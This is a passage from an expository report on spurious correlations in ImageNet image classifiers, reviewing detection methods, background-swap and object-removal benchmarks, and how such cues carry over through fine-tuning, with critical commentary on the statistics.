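A high AUC does not guarantee correct predictions either, because it depends only on the ranking. A classifier that gave every quill a probability of 0.99 and every page of handwriting 0.9 would have a perfect AUC of 1 but still classify every page as a quill. A version of ConvNeXt-L trained with extra data comes close to this, since its AUC for "quill" is 0.93 but it classifies between 71% and 76% of the photographs of handwriting as quills (Neuhaus and colleagues give both figures).

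Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs partly because classifiers had failed on them, so the scores do not measure how often a network would misclassify an ordinary photograph of a feeder or a flag. The selection can also distort comparisons between networks. The components came from the robust ResNet-50, which was also used to rank the photographs and was one of the four networks whose mistakes counted. This probably helped put it in last place, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Singla and Feizi's robust network was not used in the selection and scores almost as low. Both networks are also bad at recognizing the real objects, which lowers the AUC too. The selection may also account for some of the gap between ConvNeXt-B, another of the four, which scores 0.802, and its successor ConvNeXtV2-B, which scores 0.848.

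Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem in a small additional test by collecting ten photographs each of feeders, US flags, and the canals and buildings that accompany gondolas, without using any network's predictions or components. The robust ResNet-50 classified six of the feeders as "hummingbird", seven of the flags as "flagpole" and eight of the canal scenes as "gondola". Thirty photographs and one rather inaccurate network are not enough to establish an error rate, but the results make it unlikely that the errors are just a product of the selection.

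### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

More recent detectors try to do without human labelling of features, or without the training images. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides a picture into 196 square patches, called tokens, and still works if one is missing. They can therefore remove a patch instead of painting over it, since painting over it could itself disrupt the network. For every picture, they remove each patch in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. A journal published a revised version of the paper in April 2026.

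ImageNet's validation images come with bounding boxes, rectangles that people drew around the object. Kang and colleagues use them to compute an index for each image:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest fall from removing a patch outside the box}}{\text{largest fall from removing a patch inside the box}}$$

If the most influential patch outside the box accounts for a fall of 0.25 and the most influential patch inside accounts for a fall of 0.10, the index is 2.5. An index above 1 means the most influential patch overall lies outside the box.

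They left out 11,221 images in which the box covers nearly the whole picture, and tested three versions of ViT-B/16 on the rest. One was trained on labelled images in the usual way. The other two were first trained on unlabelled images, one with DINO and the other with MAE. On images that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.64 for the ordinary version, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The same architecture can therefore depend on surroundings to quite different degrees. In some pictures, the most influential patches covered a watermark.

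Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest averages in all three versions, between 2.6 and 5.0. This agrees well with the earlier searches. Singla and Feizi's workers had marked all five features of "space bar" as spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues report that every photograph in the "puck" part of Spurious ImageNet is classified as "puck". They explain that the puck is tiny or invisible in the training images, so networks learn the hockey players and the edge of the rink instead. "Pickelhaube" is among DINO's ten highest classes, which fits the military uniforms discussed earlier.

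But the objects in these classes are very small, and the index tends to be higher for small objects whatever the network does. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, which leaves 195 patches outside the box. Even if all the falls were random, the largest of those 195 would usually exceed the one inside the box. The boxes can also be wrong or arbitrary. The box covers only a few plants in one "rapeseed" picture and the whole field in another. Some pictures labelled "space bar" look almost the same as pictures labelled "typewriter keyboard", so the classes may be as much at fault as the network.

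Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on spurious features in misclassified images. The ordinary version's average index is higher on images that at least one version got wrong (0.94, compared with 0.64). But this holds only for fairly small objects. When the box covers more than 80 patches, the index is lower on the misclassified images, and the same is true for MAE. Object size may therefore explain much of the difference, since small objects are both harder to classify and more likely to get a high index.

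*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier's weights, not photographs. A language model fills the gaps in a short sentence, an image generator draws what the sentence describes, and the classifier scores the picture. The program then calculates how to adjust the language model's input so that the next words will produce a higher-scoring picture, and repeats this for about ten minutes per class. The final words describe what triggers the class.

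The clearest ImageNet example from Carnemolla and colleagues is "dog sled" in a robust ResNet-50. Salient ImageNet lists all of the class's top five features as spurious, and none of DEXTER's descriptions of them includes a sled. Carnemolla and colleagues also generated 100 pictures for each of 30 classes. For the 15 that Salient ImageNet associates with spurious features, DEXTER's wording triggered the class in 63% of pictures, compared with 43% for the class name alone. For the 15 associated with core features, the figures were 88% and 86%. One would expect a larger gain in the first group if the classifier depends on surroundings that the class name leaves out. But results varied widely from class to class, and many of the pictures may contain the object, so they do not show that surroundings alone are enough to trigger a class.

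*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only the probabilities that a classifier returns, which an outsider could see through a commercial service. One language model suggests how to change the description and another rewrites it, depending on whether the probability of the class has gone up or down. Each round takes about 15 seconds, so a class that reaches the limit of 1,000 rounds takes more than four hours on two high-end graphics processors.

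They tested the method on the same 30 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. The similarity between the final descriptions and the class names was 0.64 for the ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the ViT-B/16, on a scale where random words score 0.03. This measures how well the method recovers the meaning of a class, not how well it finds the class's spurious features. For example, describing "dog sled" as snow and huskies might capture exactly what the network uses, but would probably score lower than "sled". Their direct tests for spurious cues used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds and portraits of celebrities, not ImageNet.

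## Accuracy when the usual surroundings are missing

A classifier that treats water as evidence for "otter" will probably do worse on an otter on land. Neuhaus and colleagues test for the opposite error in Spurious ImageNet by showing a classifier the cue without the object. In the tests below, the object is nearly always in the picture, but its surroundings are unusual, edited or gone.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to this situation because most validation images have the usual surroundings. Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction $a_1$ of the images that show a cue and on a fraction $a_0$ of those that do not. If a share $p$ of the images show the cue, its accuracy is

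$$p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$$

Choosing a classifier by validation accuracy can mean choosing the one that does worse where the cue is rare. In an invented example, a classifier gets 90% of images right when the cue is present and 50% when it is absent, while a rival that ignores the cue gets 80% right in both cases. If 90% of the validation images show the cue, the first classifier scores 86% and beats the rival. On a collection where only 30% of the images show the cue, its accuracy falls to 62%, while the rival's stays at 80%.

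A small experiment by Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, gives a real example. They retrained a ResNet-50 on nine classes with about 500 images each, had a detection program draw boxes around objects, and computed how much of each attribution map's total lay inside a box. For "snowboard" it was 28%, and for the other eight classes between 59% and 85%. The network was often responding to the sky. Yet it got 82% of the snowboards right, more than it managed for fish or insects, so nobody reading the accuracy figures would have picked out that class. (A snowboard is also thin, and the maps have the weaknesses discussed earlier, so the 28% is only a rough figure.)

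### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds on a larger scale in *Noise or Signal*. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each group has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They cut out the object with an algorithm called GrabCut, then made several versions of each picture.

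Three versions remove the object. One blackens its bounding box, one covers the box with copies of a strip of the background, and one blackens only the area inside the object's outline. Another version keeps the object and blackens everything else. The remaining three paste the object onto the background of a different picture, which comes from the object's own group, a random group, or the next group on the list.

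The table compares two ResNet-50s. One learned only the nine groups, from all the ImageNet images that belong to them, and the other learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test images | Trained on nine groups | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a same-group background | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only, object covered by strips | 43.6% | 17.8% |

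Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the BG-gap, the difference between the second and third rows. It is 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Across all the architectures they tried, it ranged from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine groups and from 6 to 14 for networks trained on ImageNet.

The same-group row is a control. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy whatever the new background shows. The ImageNet network loses 20 points with random backgrounds, but it loses 14 even when the background comes from the right group, so the full 20 can't be attributed to the random backgrounds.

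The gap may still understate how much that network depends on context. The network distinguishes dozens of kinds of bird, but a drake pasted in front of tree branches counts as having a "same group" background. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect a background that is wrong for the species.

It is unclear why the ImageNet network has the smaller gap. Xiao and colleagues suspected its finer classes or its larger training set, and tested both. Increasing the number of classes from nine to 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

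Backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information about the class. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on the nine groups, where guessing gives 11%. Some of that accuracy comes from the way the pictures were edited, though. A network trained on cut-out objects on black, which had never seen a background, still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly. It could presumably use the size of the box covering the object, which tends to differ between fish and insects, for example.

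The paper's most quoted result is that 87.5% of objects have at least one background that makes the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over a large pool, so it is compatible with most backgrounds being harmless most of the time. If every background had a 0.1% chance of causing this error on a given object, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 2,000 backgrounds would cause it is $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. It is more worrying that a single background can cause errors on many different objects. The most effective insect background made the network classify about half (52%) of the objects from other groups as insects.

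Xiao and colleagues also claim that a network trained on the unedited pictures *needs* the background for about 35% of test images, meaning that it classified the original correctly but got it wrong with a random background. I would not take "needs" literally, since a new background can mislead the network even if it didn't need the old one, and the pasting itself can lower accuracy. This network's accuracy fell by 12 points even when the new background came from the same group.

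Networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on all the ImageNet-9 versions, including the ones without an object. But they improve faster on objects with swapped backgrounds, and the BG-gap tends to shrink. So in the networks available in 2020, progress on the benchmark came from better use of both objects and backgrounds.

### Classes that lose and classes that gain

Nine groups are too few to show which of ImageNet's classes depend on their surroundings, but *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) gives figures for each class. Piekarek and Szyc took objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and placed them on "abstract" backgrounds (white, black or random noise) and "real" ones (photographs of scenes and textures). They tested thirteen networks, from AlexNet (2012) to transformers from 2022.

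A cut-out can be hard for any network to recognize if its outline is wrong or the object is so small that little of it is left. People therefore rated each class's cut-outs, with four stars as the top rating. On real backgrounds, the most robust network, ConvNeXt-L, loses 9.5 points over all classes, 6.4 over those with three or four stars, and 4.9 over those with four. ResNet-152 loses 14.2 points over all classes and 9.3 over those with four stars. Bad cut-outs probably explain part of why the losses are smaller for the top-rated classes, but objects that cut out well may also be the large, distinctive ones that depend less on context.

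The largest losses come from classes with one or two stars. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on real backgrounds falls from 98% to 10% for "maypole", from 96% to 15% for "rugby ball" and from 85% to 7% for "pickelhaube". The drop for "pickelhaube" fits the earlier finding that classifiers use the military uniform below the helmet. But a maypole without its dancers looks like an ordinary pole, and many people would fail to name it too.

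Accuracy falls less for the four-star classes, but these losses are more trustworthy because people judged the objects recognizable on their own. For a selection of the networks, accuracy falls from 83% to 32% for "buckle", from 100% to 57% for "whistle" and from 90% to 64% for "apron".

Accuracy rises for some classes when the background is replaced. "Typewriter keyboard" rises from 54% to 74% on real backgrounds and 80% on abstract ones, and "coffee mug" from 67% to 80% on both. Averaged over all networks, "carton" rises from 41% to 52% on real backgrounds and 67% on abstract ones. The original photographs probably contain other objects that a network could name instead, and the new background removes them. All of these classes started with low accuracy, so they had room to improve, while a class at 98% has almost no room to change except downward.

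Accuracy on "garden spider" rises from 27% to 41%, which may have a more specific explanation. Szandała and Maciejewski found that VGG-11 recognizes a different class, "black and gold garden spider", mainly by the web. When they pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a web, the network classified the image as "black and gold garden spider", although it had classified both the head and the web correctly on their own. If other networks also rely on the web, one behind an ordinary garden spider would favor the wrong species, and removing it would improve accuracy.

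The choice of replacement background affects these results because no background is neutral. Across all classes, ConvNeXt-L's accuracy falls by 5.3 points on abstract backgrounds and 9.5 on real ones, probably because a real scene such as a beach is associated with more classes than a white sheet is. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and noise backgrounds. The noise has stronger coarse patterns than fine ones, as natural photographs do.

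### Sorting unedited photographs

Researchers can avoid editing images if the data already contain unusual examples. ImageNet has some photographs of otters on land, but they are hard to find. To find such images, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sort the images of a class by how strongly they show its spurious cues.

They start from the features of a robust ResNet-50 that workers had marked as spurious in the extension of Salient ImageNet. Let $\mathcal{S}(c)$ be the set of these features for class $c$, and let $r_i(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$. If $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class, the image's *spuriosity* is

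$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

An image that lies 1.5 standard deviations above the class mean on one spurious feature and 0.5 below it on another has a spuriosity of 0.5. The score only makes sense within a class. One feature, for example, responds to flowers, so it is spurious for "monarch butterfly" but core for "daisy".

The *spurious gap* of a class is a network's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Moayeri and colleagues computed it for 89 networks on the 357 classes with at least one spurious feature. Every network was less accurate on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the classes.

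This is good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary photographs and not just in collages, but it doesn't establish that the missing cue causes the whole gap. An otter on land is also likely to be in a different pose from a swimming one, and a photograph without the usual surroundings may be unusual in other ways, such as its angle or lighting.

The same classes also tend to have large gaps across networks. The correlation between two networks' class gaps averages 0.69, and the gaps vary about three times as much across classes as across networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a network's biases depend far more on its training data than on how it was trained.

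I find the conclusion plausible, but these two numbers exaggerate the support for it. A class gap rests on only twenty images. For a network that is right about 70% of the time, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.20$$

or 20 points, while a network's average over 357 classes has almost no such noise. Some extra variation across classes is therefore to be expected. All 89 networks also saw the same twenty images. If two of the low-spuriosity images happen to be blurred or wrongly labelled, every network will tend to miss them, and the gaps will agree even if the networks have no bias in common.

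In 15.7% of the classes the gap is negative, so networks do worse when the cue is present. The most extreme case is "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car and average accuracy is 54.2 points lower on the images that show it most. An image that shows a wheel and most of the car looks like a picture of a car, and ImageNet has several car classes. Moayeri and colleagues call this spurious feature collision. It could be common, because 63.8% of the spurious features they found are core features of some other class.

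*SpurLens* reports comparable gaps for models that process both images and text, using the 50 pictures of a class that show a cue most and the 50 that show it least. For "American alligator", the gap is 24.7 points for Llama 3.2 (with lily pads as the cue) and 17.3 for GPT-4o-mini (with water). For "indigo bunting", a small bird, the gaps are 6.7 and 4.7. Each figure is the largest among 32 candidate cues, and with 50 pictures at each end, a largest gap of around ten points could arise by chance, so the alligator gaps look real but the bunting gaps may well be noise.

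### Objects that are easy to overlook

In the extension of Salient ImageNet, people marked all five of the most important features as spurious for fifteen classes. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline the objects in these classes, which include "dog sled", "howler monkey", "seat belt", "ski", "balance beam", "puck", "miniskirt", "space bar", "volleyball" and "snorkel". The dataset has 19,097 training images and 750 validation images.

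For comparison, they used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet images with the objects outlined, in ten everyday classes such as "dog", "car" and "ship". Moayeri, Pope and colleagues introduced it in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022).

First, they removed the object by greying out its exact shape, greying out its whole bounding box, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. They tested a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT (a transformer), each with a new final layer trained to choose among the fifteen classes.

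| Fifteen-class accuracy | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Outline greyed out | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Bounding box greyed out | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box covered with background | 81.2% | 67.4% |

"Accuracy" doesn't quite fit the lower three rows, because the labelled object is no longer there. Guessing would score 6.7%. Greying out only the outline leaves the object's shape visible, which probably explains the somewhat higher figures in that row.

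Choosing among fifteen classes this different requires little attention to the object. A person could reasonably pick "puck" over "space bar" or "snorkel" from the ice rink alone. But the unmodified DeiT, which chooses among 1,000 classes, also gave the original label to more than half of the pictures under all three kinds of removal, several times the rate for RIVAL10.

The second test adds noise to the object or to everything around it. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. The *relative foreground sensitivity* is

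$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does, as one would hope.

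On RIVAL10, networks are on average more sensitive to the object than to the background. On Hard ImageNet the RFS was often negative, meaning the networks were more sensitive to the background. For the two fifteen-class networks, it was about −0.2 at the lower of two noise levels. At the higher level, it was −0.35 for DeiT and −0.27 for ResNet-50. With low levels of a differently scaled noise, however, these networks scored about the same on both datasets.

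Surprisingly, adversarially robust ResNets had the lowest foreground sensitivity of all the groups tested in the RIVAL10 experiments, well below ordinary ResNets. The searches in the previous section used this kind of network to produce both lists of spurious features, so the lists may somewhat exaggerate how much an ordinary network relies on each cue.

The fifteen Hard ImageNet classes encourage networks to rely on surroundings because their objects take up much less of the picture than those in RIVAL10 and are often off-centre. The standard central crop never removes more than a quarter of a RIVAL10 object, but it removes large parts of many Hard ImageNet objects and sometimes the whole object. If a similar crop removes the puck from a training picture labelled "puck", the network can learn only from the surroundings.

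Small size doesn't explain every case, since howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central in their images. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the dense foliage around the monkeys and the grass and brown dirt around the players are simply very easy to recognize. The camera angle may also be a cue, since the howler monkey images with the strongest spurious features were all taken looking up into the trees.

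ImageNet-BG provides the opposite test for some of these classes, keeping the object and replacing the background with another real one. Accuracy averaged over all the networks falls from 94% to 19% for "volleyball" and from 85% to 11% for "seat belt". The cut-outs have low ratings, so these figures alone would be weak evidence. But Hard ImageNet shows that networks mostly still give the right answer when the object is removed. Together, the two results are strong evidence that networks recognize these classes largely by context.

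### Size and position under control

In real photographs, small objects usually appear in particular kinds of scenes, so we cannot tell whether the object's size or the scene causes an error. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied size, position and background separately. They cut out each object's bounding box, used a program to fill the hole with plausible scenery, and pasted the box back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's original one or a random one from another picture.

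The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the best of their networks, which classifies 85.9% of the ordinary validation images correctly. The whole image is 224 pixels wide.

| Width of object | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
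| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

For a centred object, changing the background lowers accuracy by 12 points at a width of 112 pixels, 24 points at 84 and 39 points at 56. The network relies more on the scene as the object gets harder to see, much as the toy calculation early in this report predicts. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy less, by 3 to 10 points.

ImageNet has few pictures of small or off-centre objects for networks to train on. Fatima and colleagues found that the average object fills about half of the image and that most objects are near the centre. The class with the smallest objects is "balance beam" and the least centred is "volleyball", and both are among the fifteen classes in Hard ImageNet. Across all classes, however, the object's size and position correlate only weakly with a network's accuracy after the object is removed.

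The pasted pictures put the network at a slight disadvantage. Each box includes some of the object's original surroundings, so the join is visible, and the random background may still contain an object that ImageNet's boxes missed. Because the boxes miss some objects, an object's own background also sometimes contains a second example of it, which would inflate the figures in the first two columns.

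Backgrounds strongly associated with other classes reduce accuracy more. Fatima and colleagues took objects from ten classes that networks recognize mainly by the object (nine dog breeds and the box turtle) and put them into scenes from classes such as "snorkel", "gondola" and "volleyball". With a 112-pixel object in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base was right 79.8% of the time on the object's own background and 17.0% of the time in these scenes.

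Their comparison of two ResNet-50s also shows that ordinary accuracy can mislead. The second model was trained with heavier augmentation, in which software erased, mixed and distorted the training images. It scored higher than the first on ordinary validation images (80.3% against 76.1%), but lower at every size when the object was in the corner of a random background, for example 36.4% against 46.6% at 112 pixels.

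### When context is fair evidence

One could object that a good classifier should use context, as people do. Some classes, such as "seashore", "alp" and "valley", are themselves landscapes. Szandała and Maciejewski's box test flagged these three as suspicious because the detector had boxed a hiker or found nothing, while the network was properly relying on the landscape.

Context is more useful to a network because ImageNet gives each image only one label. If a photograph contains a desk, a monitor and a mug, the objects themselves don't determine which one the label names. The framing and the other contents of the picture may be the best clue to what the photographer, or whoever typed the search query, had in mind. A network that ignored this clue would lose information that improves its test score.

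Training a network not to rely on backgrounds can make it much less accurate on ordinary images. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects with random backgrounds and another on the unedited pictures. The first classified 73.2% of the original test images correctly, and the second 86.0%. Some of the difference must come from training the first network on collages, rather than from its ignoring the background.

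The weakness in this defence is that context is good evidence only as long as it stays typical. Suppose that 80% of the pictures of dog sleds in the training set show snow and 2% of the other pictures do. These are invented numbers. Then a picture *without* snow is less likely to show a sled, and a classifier that has learned this multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1 - 0.80}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.20$$

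When a picture shows no snow, the classifier multiplies the odds of a sled by 0.20. This is correct for a collection that resembles the training set, and it improves accuracy on the benchmark. But suppose someone uses the classifier to catalogue a museum's storeroom, where no picture shows snow. The absence of snow is then no evidence about sleds, and the correct factor is 1. The classifier still multiplies by 0.20, so if a sled's own appearance gives odds of 3 to 1, they fall to about 0.6 to 1 and the classifier mislabels it.

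Whether reliance on context is a fault depends on where the pictures will come from, which is information the network doesn't have. Such reliance is also harder to defend when sampling created the correlation, as with the watermark on cartons, than when the correlation exists in the world, as with snow around dog sleds. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues caution that removing spurious features wholesale can lower accuracy, and more for some groups than for others, as earlier work had found.

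### Harm to the score and harm in use

Spurious cues do little harm on ImageNet's own validation images. Xiao and colleagues found that the background misled their network on only about 3% of the original ImageNet-9 test pictures, meaning the network recognized the object on a random background but not on the real one. Classes with negative gaps, such as "car wheel", also lose accuracy, but elsewhere the cues mostly help. The large drops on ImageNet-W or with swapped backgrounds were measured on altered pictures, so they are not losses on the benchmark itself.

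How much harm spurious cues do in use depends on how models handle pictures that were not selected for ImageNet. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi, 2023) describes one attempt to collect such pictures, ObjectNet, whose makers hired people to photograph objects in prescribed poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) recounts that leading classifiers did dramatically worse on these photographs. Because pose, viewpoint and background all changed together, the drop is only an upper limit on the effect of unusual backgrounds, and the true effect is probably well below that.

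Bafghi's own test set consists of pictures that blind people took to find out what was in front of them. *Corner Cases* found the least reliance on the background when the object was centred and filled half of the picture, but photographers who cannot see the frame cannot easily compose a picture that way.

A classifier that relies on an object's surroundings can be adequate for one job and useless for another. A network that recognizes the inside of a car instead of the seat belt can still be used to find photographs of seat belts in an archive, but it can't tell whether a driver is wearing one, because the driver, the seat and the window are in the picture either way.

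## What carries over to other tasks and to models trained on more data

Many people who use a network trained on ImageNet replace its 1,000 classes, such as stole and carton, with a few of their own. They then train it further on photographs they have collected and perhaps checked for watermarks. Whether the network still relies on ImageNet's spurious cues depends partly on how much of it they retrain.

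They either keep the old layers unchanged as *frozen features* and train only a new final layer, or use *full fine-tuning*, which changes every layer. In both cases the new final layer starts from random weights.

### Why a cue detector survives further training

If the features are frozen, a feature that detects Chinese characters stays exactly as it was. One might still expect the new classes to ignore it, since it never responds to the new photographs. But training has no reason to set its weight to zero. With the usual loss, the gradient for the weight of feature $j$ in class $k$ on an image $x$ is

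$$\bigl(p_k(x) - t_k\bigr)\,\phi_j(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. If $\phi_j(x)$ is zero for every training image, so is the gradient, and the weight keeps its random starting value. (Many people also use weight decay, which slowly shrinks all weights, including this one.)

Real watermark detectors probably also respond weakly to other things, such as piano keys. Suppose a detector's output reaches at most 0.5 on the new training images, and the model learns a weight of 2 from it to the class "piano" because that slightly improves classification. The detector then adds at most 1 to the piano logit during training, but it adds 10 if a watermark raises its output to 5.

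Full fine-tuning can change the detector itself, but may have little reason to. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, illustrate this with a linear classifier. Its weights $w$ come from an old dataset, and training continues on new examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1. With the logistic loss, one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\bigl(\sigma(w^{T}x_i) - y_i\bigr)\,x_i$$

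where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is always a multiple of $x_i$. If a cue corresponds to a direction $u$ at right angles to all the new examples, then $u^{T}\Delta w = 0$, and the classifier's response to the cue never changes, however long the training lasts. For instance, if the third coordinate measures lettering and is zero in every new example, an old weight of 2 on that coordinate stays at 2.

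Some such directions must exist if there are fewer new examples than coordinates, as is common when people fine-tune on a small dataset. But features in a deep network share weights in the earlier layers, so training on pictures without lettering can still alter the lettering detector.

### Planted and natural cues

To test this in a real network, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18. They then adapted the network to other datasets and counted how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. As a control, they did the same with a ResNet-18 trained without the square, since a square can also cause errors by covering part of the object.

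They ran similar experiments with natural cues. The table gives the outcome under each procedure.

| Cue in the original training data | New training data | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on some dogs | No squares | Effect persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square on some dogs | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly persists | Disappears |
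| People with dogs but not with cats | Cats and dogs without people | Persists | Persists |
| Most men old, most women young | Women only, half of them old | Persists | Persists |
| Chain-link pattern, yellow disc | CIFAR-10, unaltered | Persists | Persists |

Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but the adapted networks showed no such trend. The effect carried over even when only a small share of the pictures was marked. A rare ImageNet artifact, such as the grey border on a few "mountain bike" images, could therefore carry over too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

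The result for full fine-tuning may be stronger than usual because the network was ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, the square's effect carried over in all of them with frozen features, but with full fine-tuning it seemed weaker in all of them than in ResNet-18.

The remedy that worked was to add the cue to the new data without linking it to any class, and then retrain all the layers. With frozen features, adding the cue did not fully remove the effect of the square. The original data also linked sex to age, with 4,000 old men and 1,000 young ones, and the proportions reversed for women. A network with frozen features still tended to classify men as old after retraining on equal numbers of men and women, half of each group old. This may be because the frozen features mix the cue with information the new task needs, so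 no final weights can discard the cue and keep that information.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They also find that adapted networks can inherit biases, but report that fairly small changes to the new dataset correct them, often with a negligible loss of performance. This fits the results for full fine-tuning above. However, whoever makes these changes must know which cue to balance, and few people would think of adding Chinese characters to bird photographs.

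Only the last row of the table uses unmodified ImageNet. Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern or a yellow disc over every CIFAR-10 test picture, although none of CIFAR-10's classes, such as "airplane" and "frog", is a fence or a tennis ball. The adapted networks' predictions shifted heavily towards a particular class, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch still spread their predictions almost evenly.

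Such a shift also means lower accuracy. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the test pictures, so if a model predicted "frog" for 40% of them (a hypothetical figure), at least 30% of all its predictions would be wrong.

However, neither cue is spurious in ImageNet. The chain pattern is part of a chain-link fence, and a tennis ball is yellow and round. The experiment shows that detectors of core features can carry over to a task where those features are irrelevant and mislead the network. A detector of mannequin heads could plausibly do the same, but the experiment did not include one.

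### Watermark detectors in adapted networks

The watermark is a better test because it really is a spurious cue. Bykov and colleagues froze the features of a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer for Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object. Some of the new outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters, in the same sense as the ImageNet outputs they had tested. This is unsurprising given how well some of the network's features detect the characters, but it shows that the new final layer gave these features enough weight to affect its outputs.

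An earlier paper by the same group, *DORA* (2022), describes a stricter test, in which every layer could change. Its method looks for features that respond very differently from the rest of their layer. In a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, it found one feature that responds to Latin letters and another that responds to Chinese characters. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The Latin detector's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and the Chinese detector could still detect Chinese characters.

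The Latin detector may have survived because it was useful, since X-rays often carry printed letters, for example to mark left and right. Usefulness can hardly explain why the Chinese detector also survived, but its survival fits the argument that training doesn't change features that the new pictures rarely activate.

The measurements in *DORA* show that the detector persisted after fine-tuning. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the Clever Hans effect persisted, because the detector's weight in the final layer could be near zero, in which case lettering would not affect the diagnosis. Testing this would require adding text to X-rays and comparing the network's answers with and without it.

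The Caltech-256 result leaves a similar gap, because a high AUC does not show that any answer changed. Bykov and colleagues report how accurate the adapted network was on ordinary pictures and how sensitive its outputs were, but apparently no one has published its accuracy on watermarked Caltech pictures. The yellow square experiment did measure lost accuracy on a new task, but the researchers had planted the square.

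*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) measures a drop in performance from a natural cue in networks trained without labels. Two of these networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn by treating different crops of one picture as similar. When a person stands in the middle of the picture, both crops tend to show the person, so the network can solve the training task by matching people. On photographs of fish, the researchers found that the features responded to the people rather than the fish.

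They then measured how well classifiers built on these features distinguished the fish. Accuracy on all the pictures was 82.2% for SimCLR and 83.1% for Barlow Twins. With the classes rebalanced, accuracy on the pictures that included people was lower, at 78.6% and 75.6%. The fish may also be smaller or partly hidden in these pictures, so the features probably don't account for all of the 3.6- and 7.5-point drops.

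The people here make pictures of different fish look alike to the network, which lowers accuracy, whereas the same cue in the tench pictures, the anglers' fingers, helps a classifier trained on labels. The training method matters as well as the pictures. On images of garbage trucks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself, unlike another network in the same comparison.

### Larger sets of labelled pictures

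Instead of correcting an ImageNet network, one could start from a network trained on more data. The usual ImageNet, often called ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and is part of ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues used Spurious ImageNet, their set of photographs that show a cue without the object, to compare networks trained on either set or on both. The scores are mean AUCs, so 1 is perfect.

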